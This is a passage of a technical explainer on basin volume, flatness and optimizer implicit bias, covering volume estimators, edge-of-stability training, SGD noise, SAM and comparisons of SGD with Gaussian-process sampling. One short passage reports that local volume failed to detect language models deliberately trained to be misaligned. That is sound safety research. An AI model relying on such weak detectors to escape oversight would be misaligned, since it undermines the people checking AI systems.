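Huang and colleagues concluded that an optimizer is very unlikely to end at a bad minimum by accident. That follows for a random search, but for gradient descent it also requires that the density ratio doesn't cancel the volume ratio. They also trained one architecture with 11 gradient methods and 2 other methods, and all 13 generalized far better than a linear model with a comparable number of parameters. They inferred that the shape of the loss matters more than the optimizer. The experiment shows that many optimizers avoid bad minima, but they could share some other bias besides one toward large volumes.

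### Why the estimate is far too small

The average of r(u)ⁿ over all directions is exactly right, but the average over a few thousand random directions is almost always far too low. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and a quadratic loss, with curvature 1 along half the weights and 0.01 along the other half. At ε = ½ the half-widths are 1 and 10, so the volume is 10^500 times that of the unit ball. Along a random direction, 1/r² is the average of the curvatures weighted by the squares of the direction's components. In 1,000 dimensions this weighted average is nearly always close to the plain average, 0.505, so r(u) is about 1.41 and r(u)ⁿ is about 10^148.

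Sampling more directions helps very little, because a random draw almost never produces one of the directions that account for most of the volume. Those directions have about 99 percent of their squared length in the flat half of weight space, and a random draw produces one about once in 10^350 attempts. The table compares this minimum with one that has curvature 0.4 along every weight. Volumes are given as multiples of the unit ball's volume.

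| | Curvatures 1 and 0.01 | Curvature 0.4 throughout |
|---|---|---|
| True volume | 10^500 | 10^199 |
| Typical single direction | 10^148 | 10^199 |
| Typical average of 3,000 directions | 10^181 | 10^199 |
| Typical average of a million directions | 10^193 | 10^199 |

The estimator ranks the second minimum above the first, although the first has 10^301 times the volume. In effect, it measures the trace of the Hessian, because a typical direction gives the volume of a ball with the average curvature, which is the lower bound that the trace provides. *Hessian and Basin volume*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes the same criticism and adds that the true region is usually infinite, so the median estimate rises without limit as the number of samples grows.

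The error grows with the size of the network. If the standard deviation of the curvatures is about as large as their mean, as it usually is in neural networks, Scherlis and Belrose's formula for the variation between random directions implies that the natural logarithm of a single sample has a standard deviation of about √(n/2). They state a figure of order n, but their derivation has an extra factor of n in the variance. If that logarithm were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its average would fall short of the true log-volume by σ²/2, or about n/4. The average of k samples is close to the largest sample divided by k, so in practice one direction determines the result.

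### Sampling the flat directions more often

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by drawing flat directions more often and correcting for having done so. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P, called a preconditioner, to get v = Pu, and find the radius r along v. The estimate becomes

V ≈ ωₙ × average of (r/|v|)ⁿ

This amounts to stretching and squeezing weight space before measuring. P has determinant 1, so the change of coordinates preserves volume. In the example with curvatures 1 and 0.01, if P multiplies the flat directions by √10 and divides the steep ones by √10, the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius √10 in the new coordinates. Every direction then gives an estimate of exactly 10^500.

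For a quadratic cost, the ideal P is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian. Large networks need a method that takes less computation, so Scherlis and Belrose also try the diagonal of the Hessian, a fast approximation of that diagonal called HesScale, and the running averages that the Adam optimizer already stores during training. One of these averages tracks each weight's squared gradient, a rough guide to the curvature along that weight.

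A user can choose between preconditioners without knowing the true volume, because the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one. The estimator is never negative and its average is the true volume, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds the true volume by a factor of 10^m with probability at most 10^−m. An overestimate by 100 orders of magnitude therefore has a probability of at most 10^−100, and 100 orders of magnitude is small when the samples vary over thousands or millions of orders of magnitude.

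This guarantee applies to each volume separately, not to the ratio of two volumes. Even if the estimate for network A is 10^5,000 times the estimate for network B, B could still have the larger region, because its volume may be underestimated by more. Scherlis and Belrose recognize that a sophisticated preconditioner could favour one anchor over another, so they always report the estimate without preconditioning as well. Agreement between the two estimates is reassuring but doesn't prove the ranking, since both can miss the same long directions.

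### Replacing ordinary volume with starting probability

Long directions cause problems for the estimator, and infinite ones make ordinary volume meaningless. In the handwritten digit data set that Scherlis and Belrose used, several pixels are blank in every held-out image. The weights on those pixels can take any value without changing predictions on the held-out images, so the region is infinitely long along each of these weights.

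Scherlis and Belrose therefore measure the region by the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to it. Along each direction from the anchor, they replace rⁿ with the integral, over the distance t from 0 to r, of t^(n−1) times the Gaussian density of the starting weights. This integral is finite even if r is infinite. The Gaussian is centred on the origin, not the anchor.

*Hessian and Basin volume* also recommends weighting by the initialization distribution, but leaves open whether the Gaussian should instead match the length of the weight vector at the end of training, and what to do if that length peaks partway through. For predicting where training ends, the initialization distribution is the right choice. When landing probability is split into volume and density, the volume term uses the distribution that the starting weights come from, and the density term accounts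 for any later growth of the weights.

Under this measure, the volume around a network falls when its weights grow, even if the region keeps its shape. If the weights are typically twice as large as at initialization, the Gaussian density at the anchor is e^(1.5n) times lower, or about 20 million orders of magnitude for a network with 31 million weights. So the volume can fall during training because the weights grew, because the region narrowed, or both.

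### Results for three networks

Scherlis and Belrose tested their method on networks with 4,810, 3.4 million and 31 million weights. They set the threshold at 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) except when they varied it. They computed the divergence on inputs held out from training.

On the smallest network, which classifies handwritten digits, the diagonal of the Hessian, HesScale and Adam's second-moment average all raised the estimate by similarly large amounts with 3,000 directions. The full Hessian, which is the ideal choice for a quadratic cost, barely raised it. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suggest that the locally flattest directions may be slightly out of line with the longest directions of the region, but they cannot explain why a diagonal matrix does so much better. The result is a reason for caution about the quadratic volume formula, which relies on the same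 local curvature.

Scherlis and Belrose's network with 3.4 million weights is a variant of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They also trained a poisoned copy, which fits the training images but does worse on new ones. At the end of training, the poisoned copy had the smaller volume, with and without preconditioning, and also when they measured the divergence on clean training images, where the two networks behave alike. For much of training, however, until about 30,000 steps, the poisoned copy had the larger volume. They explain that poisoning slows learning at first, and that volume falls as a network learns more. A comparison between networks at different stages of learning can therefore reflect how much each has learned.

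For the largest network, a small language model called Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of a random draw from the initialization distribution behaving like the trained network is about 1 in 10^(3.6×10⁸). They compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The figure amounts to 11.6 decimal digits, or about 39 bits, per weight. Listing the weights as standard 32-bit numbers would describe the network in fewer bits. Either the trained weights lie far out in the tail of the initialization distribution, or the estimate is still much too low, or both. By Markov's inequality, the true probability is almost certainly not much smaller than the estimate, but it could be larger by millions of orders of magnitude.

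Scherlis and Belrose also varied the threshold ε. For Pythia, and for ConvNeXt between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats, the volume grew roughly in proportion to ε^(n/2), as it would for a quadratic cost with no flat directions. This seems to conflict with Lau and colleagues' estimate of the learning coefficient, which was about 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million weights, far below n/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the difference comes from using the divergence instead of the loss, or from the Gaussian, which limits the contribution of flat directions. The estimator could also produce the exponent. A finite sample of directions would almost never include one without curvature, and the radius along any direction with some curvature grows as √ε. Its n-th power therefore grows as ε^(n/2), even if the true volume follows a much smaller exponent.

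Follow-up work found little practical use for these volumes. EleutherAI, the research group of Scherlis and Belrose, applied the method to networks with random weights. It had expected more layers and larger weights to make the functions more complex, but neither lowered the volume. In networks it trained on modular addition, those with ReLU units and those with GELU units, a smoother alternative, had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks eventually generalized.

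EleutherAI then tested whether small volumes could identify language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Volume distinguished these models poorly from normal ones. In a related test on detecting unusual inputs, the simplest volume score did worse than chance. After these results, the group no longer planned further work on local volume.

### Minima from larger data sets

Fan and colleagues used the estimator to compare networks trained on smaller and larger parts of the same data set. They drew 500 directions per network and tested 100 distances along each. They measured the loss on the smaller part and set the threshold at 0.1, or at 0.01 for modular arithmetic, where the losses are much smaller.

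In the loss landscape of 60 MNIST images, the minimum found by training on those 60 images had far more volume than the minimum found by training on all 60,000. The networks' average test accuracies were 67.5 and 97.7 percent, respectively. For the image data sets, the minimum found with a given amount of data always had more volume in the loss landscape of that data than the minima found with more data. The pattern held with 50 directions instead of 500, with a lower threshold, and with SGD in place of AdamW, a variant of Adam.

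These results fit the volume hypothesis, but the comparison is partly biased in its favour. A network trained on 60,000 images has to satisfy many constraints that the 60 images do not impose, so it is likely to be sensitive to more of its weights. Poisoned networks also satisfy extra constraints. A network trained on other data may also start with a higher loss on the 60 images. If that loss were 0.05, only half of the threshold would remain, which would shrink the volume of a quadratic region by a factor of 2^(n/2). For the MNIST network, with about 235,000 weights, that is about 35,000 orders of magnitude, even if the curvature were the same.

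The pattern did not always hold on the spiral problem, known as the swiss roll, or on modular arithmetic. In both, the minimum found by training on a larger data set was sometimes smaller than minima found with even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be enough of these smaller minima to make up for their size. They also note that the differences were no larger than the variation between random seeds, and that for the swiss roll the choice of threshold can change which minimum appears larger. The smaller minima may be more numerous, but testing this would require counting them, which this estimator cannot do.

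In Fan and colleagues' experiments on modular arithmetic, the volume unexpectedly fell during grokking. It fell steadily as they extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data), while test accuracy rose dramatically. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move to a solution with a lower λ. Both can be true, because a region with a lower λ can still be smaller at a threshold of 0.01. But anyone who argues that grokking happens because training moves towards larger volume has to specify the threshold.

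Fan and colleagues also found a regularity across image data sets. If D is the number of training examples and r_max is the largest of the sampled radii for the network trained on them, then over three orders of magnitude

r_max ∝ D^a

The exponent a was −0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST, −0.34 for one on CIFAR-10 and −0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST. For the first network, a thousand times more data shrinks the radius to 28 percent and the volume by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent depends on the method, though, and was −0.26 for the same network with a threshold of 0.01. The law describes the longest radius found among 500 random directions, so it may not hold for the true volume.

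### Applying the rescaling test

Huang and colleagues ended by asking how to define volume in a space where rescaling leaves the function unchanged. Rescaling is linear, so it takes straight lines to straight lines, and it leaves the loss unchanged. It therefore maps the star-shaped region around one anchor exactly onto the region around the rescaled anchor. For layers with n₁ and n₂ weights, this multiplies the region's ordinary volume by α^(n₁−n₂), the same factor as for the local quadratic volume.

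Fan and colleagues found that for the running example, f(x) = w₂w₁x, the star-shaped region has the same area at every minimum (b, 1/b). They left open whether this holds in higher dimensions. The area stays the same here because each layer has one weight, so rescaling by α multiplies the area by α⁰ = 1. Their MNIST network has 200,960 weights and biases going into its first hidden layer and 32,768 weights coming out. Rescaling that layer by 1.1 multiplies the ordinary volume by about 10^6,960. Rescaling it by 6 changes the volume by about 131,000 orders of magnitude, slightly more than the thousandfold increase in data does.

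An estimate from a few random directions doesn't change by this factor when the weights are rescaled. Suppose two layers have 1,000 weights each, with curvature 1 along nearly every direction. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the other's by 10 leaves the true volume unchanged because the layers are the same size. But the curvatures become 0.01 and 100, so the average curvature rises to about 50 and the typical estimate falls by a factor of about 10^1,700. Preconditioning with the diagonal of the Hessian mostly solves this problem, because the preconditioner rescales along with the weights. The correction isn't exact because Scherlis and Belrose add a small constant to the preconditioner's denominator.

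To handle rescaling, Fan and colleagues instead multiply the random change to each weight by the norm of its layer or filter, then scale all the changes by a common number c. Rescaling a layer changes its norm by the same factor, so the loss crosses the threshold at the same c in every rescaled copy. If c serves as the radius, the estimate is therefore the same for all copies. It then measures the region's size relative to the weights, much as adaptive sharpness does, and no longer equals the region's ordinary volume or its probability at initialization.

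Rescaled copies of a network have different volumes under the Gaussian measure. The table shows this for two copies in the running example, using standard Gaussian starting weights, ε = 0.005 and gradient descent with very small steps.

| | Around (1, 1) | Around (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of x in the star-shaped region | 0.44 to 2.04 | 4.4 to 20.4 |
| Area | 0.243 | 0.243 |
| Probability at initialization | 0.011 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
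| Probability that training ends there | 0.45 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

As with curvature, this difference is correct for predicting which region of weight space training reaches. The initialization probabilities differ by a factor of about a million and the landing probabilities by a factor of about 16 million, whereas the equal areas would imply equal probabilities.

This difference is a problem for predicting which function training reaches. The initialization distribution gives the whole low-loss strip on the positive branch a probability of about 0.013. The region around (1, 1) accounts for about five sixths of that probability, while the region around (10, 0.1) accounts for less than a millionth. Someone who measured only around (10, 0.1) would conclude that the function is extremely rare. The same error could affect a comparison between two trained networks if one had much less balanced layers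 than the other.

Rescaling can reduce this error. Each rescaled copy's region contains only weights that behave like the anchor, so the region's probability is a lower bound on the probability of the function. One can therefore rescale the anchor, repeat the estimate and keep the largest value. Adding the probabilities of all the copies' regions would give a better bound if the regions didn't overlap. Pakman and colleagues avoid anchors by using density-of-states sampling, which estimates how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy.

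Even an exact initialization probability gives only the volume term of the landing probability. Scherlis and Belrose suggest including the density term as well by measuring the region of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. The probability of that region would be almost exactly the landing probability. They think the training Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the final weights respond to small changes in the starting weights, could make this possible.

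## Allowing for step size, gradient noise and starting point

The density term depends on how training moves the weights. Training can be much more likely to reach one region than another of equal volume because of the step size, gradient noise and starting point. Some of these effects favour flat regions, but they depend on particular curvatures, not on volume.

### The step size limits the curvature

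Near a minimum with a single weight, the loss is about ½λu², where u is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λu, so a step of size η changes the distance to

u − ηλu = (1 − ηλ)u

After t steps, the distance to the minimum is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times what it was. It shrinks only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ < 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit on λ is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the distance by −0.9, so the run jumps from one side of the minimum to the other while getting closer. At a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the run is 117 times as far away. With many weights, the same condition applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so gradient descent can settle only where the largest eigenvalue is below 2/η.

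In the running example, the largest eigenvalue at (b, 1/b) is b² + 1/b². With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only where b is between 0.224 and 4.47. Minima with b above 4.47 give the same function, but a run can stay at one only if a step lands exactly on it.

Runs that start near such a minimum either diverge or move along the valley to a flatter place. Write r = xy − 1 for the error. Expanding one step of gradient descent gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the two weights:

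new (x² − y²) = old (x² − y²) × (1 − η²r²)

A run that starts at (5, 0.21) with η = 0.1 has an initial loss of 0.001 and sharpness of 25. Its error changes sign and grows by about half at each step, until the loss reaches 8.4 on the twelfth step. By then the errors are large enough to shrink the imbalance quickly, and the run settles near (3.6, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. A run that starts at (10, 0.11) diverges.

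Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, studied the same loss for products of more than two weights. At each step they measured the sharpness of the minimum the run would reach if all later steps were infinitely small. They proved that this sharpness never rises during gradient descent, for a large set of starting points and step sizes. If the loss is already small when this sharpness falls below 2/η, the sharpness hardly falls any further, so the run ends at a minimum with sharpness just under 2/η. In experiments they saw the same steady decline in standard image classifiers.

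The run above, with only two weights, ended with sharpness well below the limit of 2/η. This agrees with *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which notes that matrix factorization and two-layer networks often end further below this limit than deep networks do.

Gradient descent can stay near a minimum even when the curvature there is above the limit. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) gives the example of the loss ¼(x² − 1)², where the curvature at x = 1 is 2 and the largest stable step size is 1. With a step size of 1.01, gradient descent keeps jumping between about 0.95 and 1.05. It never converges, but its loss stays near 0.002, so with a threshold of 0.005 it counts as having reached the low-loss region around that minimum.

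Finite steps can also affect which minimum gradient descent reaches when the minima have Hessians with equal eigenvalues. For the loss x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 2 at every minimum, but Josz reports that gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps converges to the origin, which is the flattest minimum when the fourth-order term is taken into account.

### Training at the edge of stability

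The 2/η limit matters in practice because full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, usually reaches it. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found this by training many kinds of network. While the sharpness (here the largest Hessian eigenvalue) was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which they call progressive sharpening. Once it reached 2/η, it stopped rising and stayed at or just above that value. The loss then went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

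One of their experiments shows that the step size holds the sharpness down. They trained a network with η = 2/200 until its sharpness settled at 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again, and kept rising until training was back at the edge of stability.

The limit on sharpness can be far below the sharpness that training would otherwise reach. For a VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues computed the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps, and the sharpness along it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Training with a step size small enough to follow the whole path would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16, which caps the sharpness at about 12.5, took 329. For many of their networks, gradient descent followed the small-step path until the sharpness reached 2/η, so the step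 size determined where it left the path.

In these results, gradient descent mostly moved towards sharper regions until it neared the limit set by the step size, which does not fit the picture of it drifting towards flat ones. Raw sharpness is therefore a poor guide to which of two solutions is more likely if the same step size produced both, because both will have a sharpness near 2/η. However, with the cross-entropy loss used for classification, sharpness typically dropped at the end of training, and it rose less in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks.

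Momentum, which adds a share β of the previous step to the current one, changes the limit on sharpness. Cohen and colleagues derive a limit of (2 + 2β)/η for the usual (Polyak) form and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov's variant. With η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, these limits are 38 and 13.6. In the running example, the largest b at which training can settle is then 6.16 with Polyak momentum and 3.67 with Nesterov's, compared with 4.47 without momentum.

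To study smaller step sizes, Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three kinds of image classifier with ten optimizers that differ in how they use past gradients, and varied the step size over about seven orders of magnitude. They multiplied each step size by the total weight that the optimizer gives to current and past gradients, which is 10 for ordinary momentum with β = 0.9. After this adjustment, the optimizers' sharpness curves nearly coincided until each reached its own stability limit. Progressive sharpening was not universal, since at the smallest step sizes the sharpness ended below its starting value. But the loss in those runs had barely changed after 200,000 steps, so they give little evidence about which minimum training reaches.

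### Adaptive optimizers

Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, the curvature that matters for stability is the largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H, which is the Hessian measured with the optimizer's own metric. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that during full-batch training this eigenvalue usually settles at

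(2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η)

where β₁ is Adam's momentum setting. At the common value of 0.9, this is 38/η. Seven other adaptive optimizers and variants of Adam also settled near their own limits.

However, the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian usually kept rising. When training enters a steep region, the gradients grow and the divisors in P grow with them, so the steps become small enough for training to continue. When Cohen and colleagues froze the divisors partway through training, the ordinary sharpness mostly stopped rising. They conclude that adaptive optimizers are liable to find solutions with higher curvature than plain gradient descent does, and they cite a VGG network that ended 40 times as sharp with an adaptive optimizer as with SGD.

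Adam's version of sharpness also changes under rescaling, though less than ordinary sharpness does. If the recent errors in the running example had a typical size of c, the gradients near (b, 1/b) were about c/b for x and cb for y. The largest eigenvalue of P⁻¹H is then (b + 1/b)/c, which is about five times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). The largest eigenvalue of H is about 50 times as large.

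### The starting point

Infinitely small steps keep x² − y² constant in the running example because x² and y² both change at the rate −2rxy. A run therefore ends with the imbalance it started with, at a sharpness of

√((x₀² − y₀²)² + 4)

where x₀ and y₀ are the starting weights. A start at (0.1, 0.2) has an imbalance of −0.03 and ends at (0.99, 1.01) with a sharpness of 2.0. A start at (0.1, 3) has an imbalance of −8.99 and ends at (0.33, 3.0) with a sharpness of 9.2. Both runs end with the same function and zero loss. Neither the volume nor the curvature around the end point had any influence on where they stopped.

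How much the step size matters therefore depends on the starting distribution. If x and y start from a standard Gaussian, about one start in 90,000 has an imbalance that leads to a minimum sharper than 20, the limit at η = 0.1. If the standard deviation is 3, about 18 percent of starts do.

Constant quantities of this kind come from symmetries. Josz shows that linear symmetries of a loss, such as rescaling, give rise to quadratic quantities that stay constant under continuous gradient descent. Kreisler and colleagues note that in deeper products of weights, the differences between the ordered squared weights all stay constant. Rescaling changes these differences, so a measure unaffected by rescaling does not reflect the part of the starting point that training preserves.

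Large steps weaken this dependence on the starting point. For deep linear networks, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) finds that sustained oscillation past the stability limit drives the imbalance between layers towards zero. With small or stable steps, the imbalance mostly remains. Two runs that start from the same weights but use different step sizes can therefore end with differently balanced layers.

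### Gradient descent without noise

Even within one quadratic valley, plain gradient descent fails to match the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose derive this from a round Gaussian cloud of starting weights with unit variance, whose covariance after a time t is

exp(−2Ht)

In a direction with curvature λ, the cloud's width is e^(−λt), whereas the posterior width is proportional to 1/√λ. The cloud therefore shrinks exponentially faster along steep directions, and most of the remaining spread lies along flat ones.

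As t grows, the cloud shrinks to a point whatever the curvature. If training is equally likely to start in the basin of attraction of either of two quadratic valleys, it ends in each half the time, even if one has 10¹⁰⁰ times the volume of the other. The density ratio then exactly cancels the volume ratio. Training favors the larger valley only if it is more likely to start in that valley's basin or if something else in the training process favors that valley.

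Training also stops after a finite time, so the starting point matters in the flattest directions. With η = 0.1, 10,000 steps amount to t = 1,000, after which a direction with curvature 0.0001 still has 90 percent of its starting displacement. Since most Hessian eigenvalues of large networks are close to zero, the end point can depend on the initialization in most directions.

### What gradient noise adds

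The gradient from a small batch equals the full gradient plus a random error. Near a good fit, analyses of SGD usually take the covariance of this error to be roughly proportional to the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the steep directions. Diffusion analyses replace the separate steps of SGD by a continuous random motion with a pull down the gradient. In a direction with curvature λ and noise of strength s, the long-run variance of the weights is

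s/(2λ)

If s is the same in every direction, the variance is proportional to 1/λ, as in the posterior. If s is proportional to λ, the curvature cancels and the weights spread equally far in every direction. This spread raises the loss more in steep directions, which makes a steep valley easier to leave.

This effect can be very large. If the gradient noise from one example has a variance equal to the curvature λ, the typical time a run takes to cross a barrier of height Δ between two valleys in a single weight grows like exp(2BΔ/(ηλ)), where B is the batch size, η is the step size and λ is measured in the starting valley. With B = 32, η = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1, this factor is about 8 × 10¹³ for a curvature of 2 and 1.9 for a curvature of 100, so a run would leave the sharp valley almost at once and almost never leave the flat one. With noise of fixed strength, the exponent would not depend on the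 curvature.

This is the usual argument that SGD escapes from sharp minima, and it requires strong assumptions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* assumes that the Fisher matrix is positive definite, that the training loss is zero at every minimum, that the noise covariance equals η/B times the Fisher matrix, and that distinct minima are separated by barriers of at least some fixed height.

The zero-loss and noise assumptions conflict. If every training example has its lowest possible loss at a minimum, each example's gradient is zero there, and so is the noise. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* also tested the noise assumption and found that the covariance is proportional to the Fisher matrix, but the constant is not η/B. The value η/B comes from a limit of very small steps and very large batches. The barrier assumption does not describe networks whose minima form connected valleys. In the running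 example, training can move from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) without crossing a barrier.

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, avoid the conflict by letting the noise shrink in proportion to the loss. Under SGD with a batch size of 1, the expected square of a small displacement from a perfect fit grows unless the trace of the Hessian is at most 2/η. For full-batch gradient descent, only the largest eigenvalue has to be below 2/η. A minimum with 1,000 directions of curvature 0.1 has a trace of 100. At η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so full-batch descent can easily settle at this minimum but SGD cannot.

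They also prove that SGD leaves a low-loss region exponentially fast if the square root of the sum of the Hessian's squared eigenvalues is too large, provided the noise's alignment with the Hessian stays above a minimum level. The proof does not rely on a barrier or a long-run equilibrium. Their conditions rule out some minima but do not determine how often SGD reaches the rest.

Both limits set a lower bound on the quadratic volume. With 1,000 curved directions, the bound from the largest eigenvalue is lower by a factor of 10^1,500, so SGD with tiny batches rules out small volumes that full-batch descent allows. Above its bound, neither condition favours larger volumes over smaller ones.

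SGD can oscillate around a minimum because the minimum does not fit every example, so oscillation alone is not evidence that SGD is avoiding a sharp minimum. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) trains a model with one weight to fit the values 1 and −1, one value at a time. Every step is stable, but the weight still jitters around 0 with an amplitude of √(η/(2 − η)), or 0.23 at a step size of η = 0.1. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) similarly finds that below its stability limit SGD converges to a minimum that fits every example, but wanders randomly around one that does not.

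In their 2021 experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of real networks trained with SGD does not always settle at a fixed value. Larger steps and smaller batches lower it, but Cohen and colleagues knew of no formula that predicted its value.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2021 as a training method that seeks flat regions on purpose. It minimizes the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding the exact worst point at every step would take too long, so SAM uses the gradient to approximate it. Each update has two parts:

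1. Move uphill to w̃ = w + ρ∇L(w)/|∇L(w)|.
2. Compute the gradient at w̃ and apply it to the original weights, so that w becomes w − η∇L(w̃).

In the running example, this breaks the rule that keeps x² − y² constant. Close to the valley floor, each SAM step reduces the imbalance by a fraction of at least about 2ηρ², which is 0.2 percent when η = ρ = 0.1. A run that arrives near (0.33, 3.0) with a sharpness of 9.2 then moves along the valley towards (1, 1), and its sharpness falls below 2.4 within 1,000 steps. With very small gradient descent steps, the sharpness would have stayed at 9.2.

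SAM minimizes worst-case sharpness rather than maximizing volume, so it favours the minimum with curvatures 2 and 2 over the one with curvatures 100 and 0.01, even though the second has a larger region around it. Networks trained with SAM often generalize better, but Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found that reduced sharpness alone does not explain this.

### What invariant measures leave out

At η = 0.1, the step size separates minima in the running example that adaptive sharpness treats as identical.

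| Minimum | Largest eigenvalue in adaptive sharpness | Largest ordinary eigenvalue | Can gradient descent settle there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| (4, 0.25) | 2 | 16.1 | Yes |
| (5, 0.2) | 2 | 25.0 | No |
| (10, 0.1) | 2 | 100 | No |

Dong and Cheng would object that nothing important is lost here, because moving along the valley changes only the representation of a function, and complexity should belong to the function. That is a good reason to use an invariant measure when comparing what two networks compute, but such a measure does not determine which functions training can reach. In the loss with solutions at xy = 1 and xy = 3, both solutions have a quotient curvature of 1, but the lowest ordinary eigenvalue that rescaling can reach is 2 for xy = 1 and 6 for xy = 3. If η is above 1/3, the limit 2/η is below 6, so no run can settle at xy = 3, while xy = 1 stays available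 until η reaches 1.

The relevant measure here is the lowest ordinary sharpness among all rescaled copies of a function. Rescaling does not change it, but it does depend on ordinary length in weight space, because plain gradient descent uses that length.

This suggests an experiment for larger networks. Researchers could train from the same set of starting weights at several step sizes, identify the function each run reaches, and estimate the lowest sharpness among that function's rescaled copies. If ordinary sharpness helps predict which functions gradient descent can reach, a function should disappear from the results once 2/η falls below its lowest sharpness. A measure that depends only on the function, or only on the initialization distribution, predicts the same results at every step size.

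## Comparing gradient descent with random sampling of weights

Random sampling draws weights from a fixed distribution and keeps the draws that fit the training data, so it has no step size, gradient noise or training path. The chance that a kept draw lies in a given region is proportional to the region's volume under that distribution. Gradient descent would reach regions with the same probabilities if the density ratio between any two regions were 1, and researchers have tested the volume hypothesis by comparing the results of the two methods. The main obstacle is the number of draws needed, because a function that labels examples at random fits n binary labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 examples.

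### Counting how often SGD reaches each function

Mingard and colleagues ran the most direct test, estimating both probabilities for individual functions. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs learned to tell even digits from odd ones using 10,000 MNIST images. They defined a function as one way of labelling 100 test images as even or odd, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. To estimate how often SGD reaches each function, they trained the network from a million random starts, stopped each run at the first epoch without training errors and counted how often each labelling occurred.

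Guessing weights that fit 10,000 labels is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the volumes with a Gaussian process. As the hidden layers of a random network get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution with a known covariance. When some values of a joint Gaussian are fixed, the distribution of the others can be found with a standard calculation. They fixed the training outputs at the labels, coded as −1 and +1, drew a million sets of outputs for the test images from the resulting distribution, and took the sign of each output as its label.

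This method only approximates the volume, because the Gaussian is exact only for infinitely wide layers and the calculation favours weights whose training outputs are close to −1 or +1, whereas a perfect classifier only needs outputs with the right sign. For networks trained with the cross-entropy loss, Mingard and colleagues required only the right sign. That calculation has no exact formula, so they used expectation propagation, which replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian, and they consider the results less accurate.

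The two methods agreed closely. Both found the same 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under either method, and a function's probabilities under the two methods typically differed by less than a factor of 10. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process.

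A function that appears ten times in a million samples has about 10²⁵ times the volume of the average function, so a factor of 10 in the density is small by comparison. This supports the modest version of the volume hypothesis, in which the volume term is larger than the density term. But SGD never reached the low-volume functions, so nobody could measure its probabilities for them. Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that the match extends to them.

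The 913 functions are also less independent than they look. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so multiplying the error rates of single images gives a good estimate of a function's probability under both methods. Much of the agreement could therefore come from both methods often misclassifying the same few images, which other learning methods might do too.

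The match held, with some scatter, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on 45,000 film reviews and for several variants of SGD. It became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. It mostly broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20 percent of the training labels. The average test error was then 13.4 percent for the optimizer and 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3 percent of the Gaussian process samples but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues explain that volumes predict the outcome of training only if they differ enough to outweigh the other influences on it. With corrupted labels, the volumes are more evenly spread over functions.

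Training settings also changed the result while the volumes stayed fixed. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss, the average test error was 1.13 percent for batches of 32 images, 2.20 percent for 128 and 2.67 percent for 512. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. That is reasonable for explaining why networks generalize at all, but the differences could matter for predicting which of two fairly common functions a particular training run will reach.

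### Guessing weights until they fit

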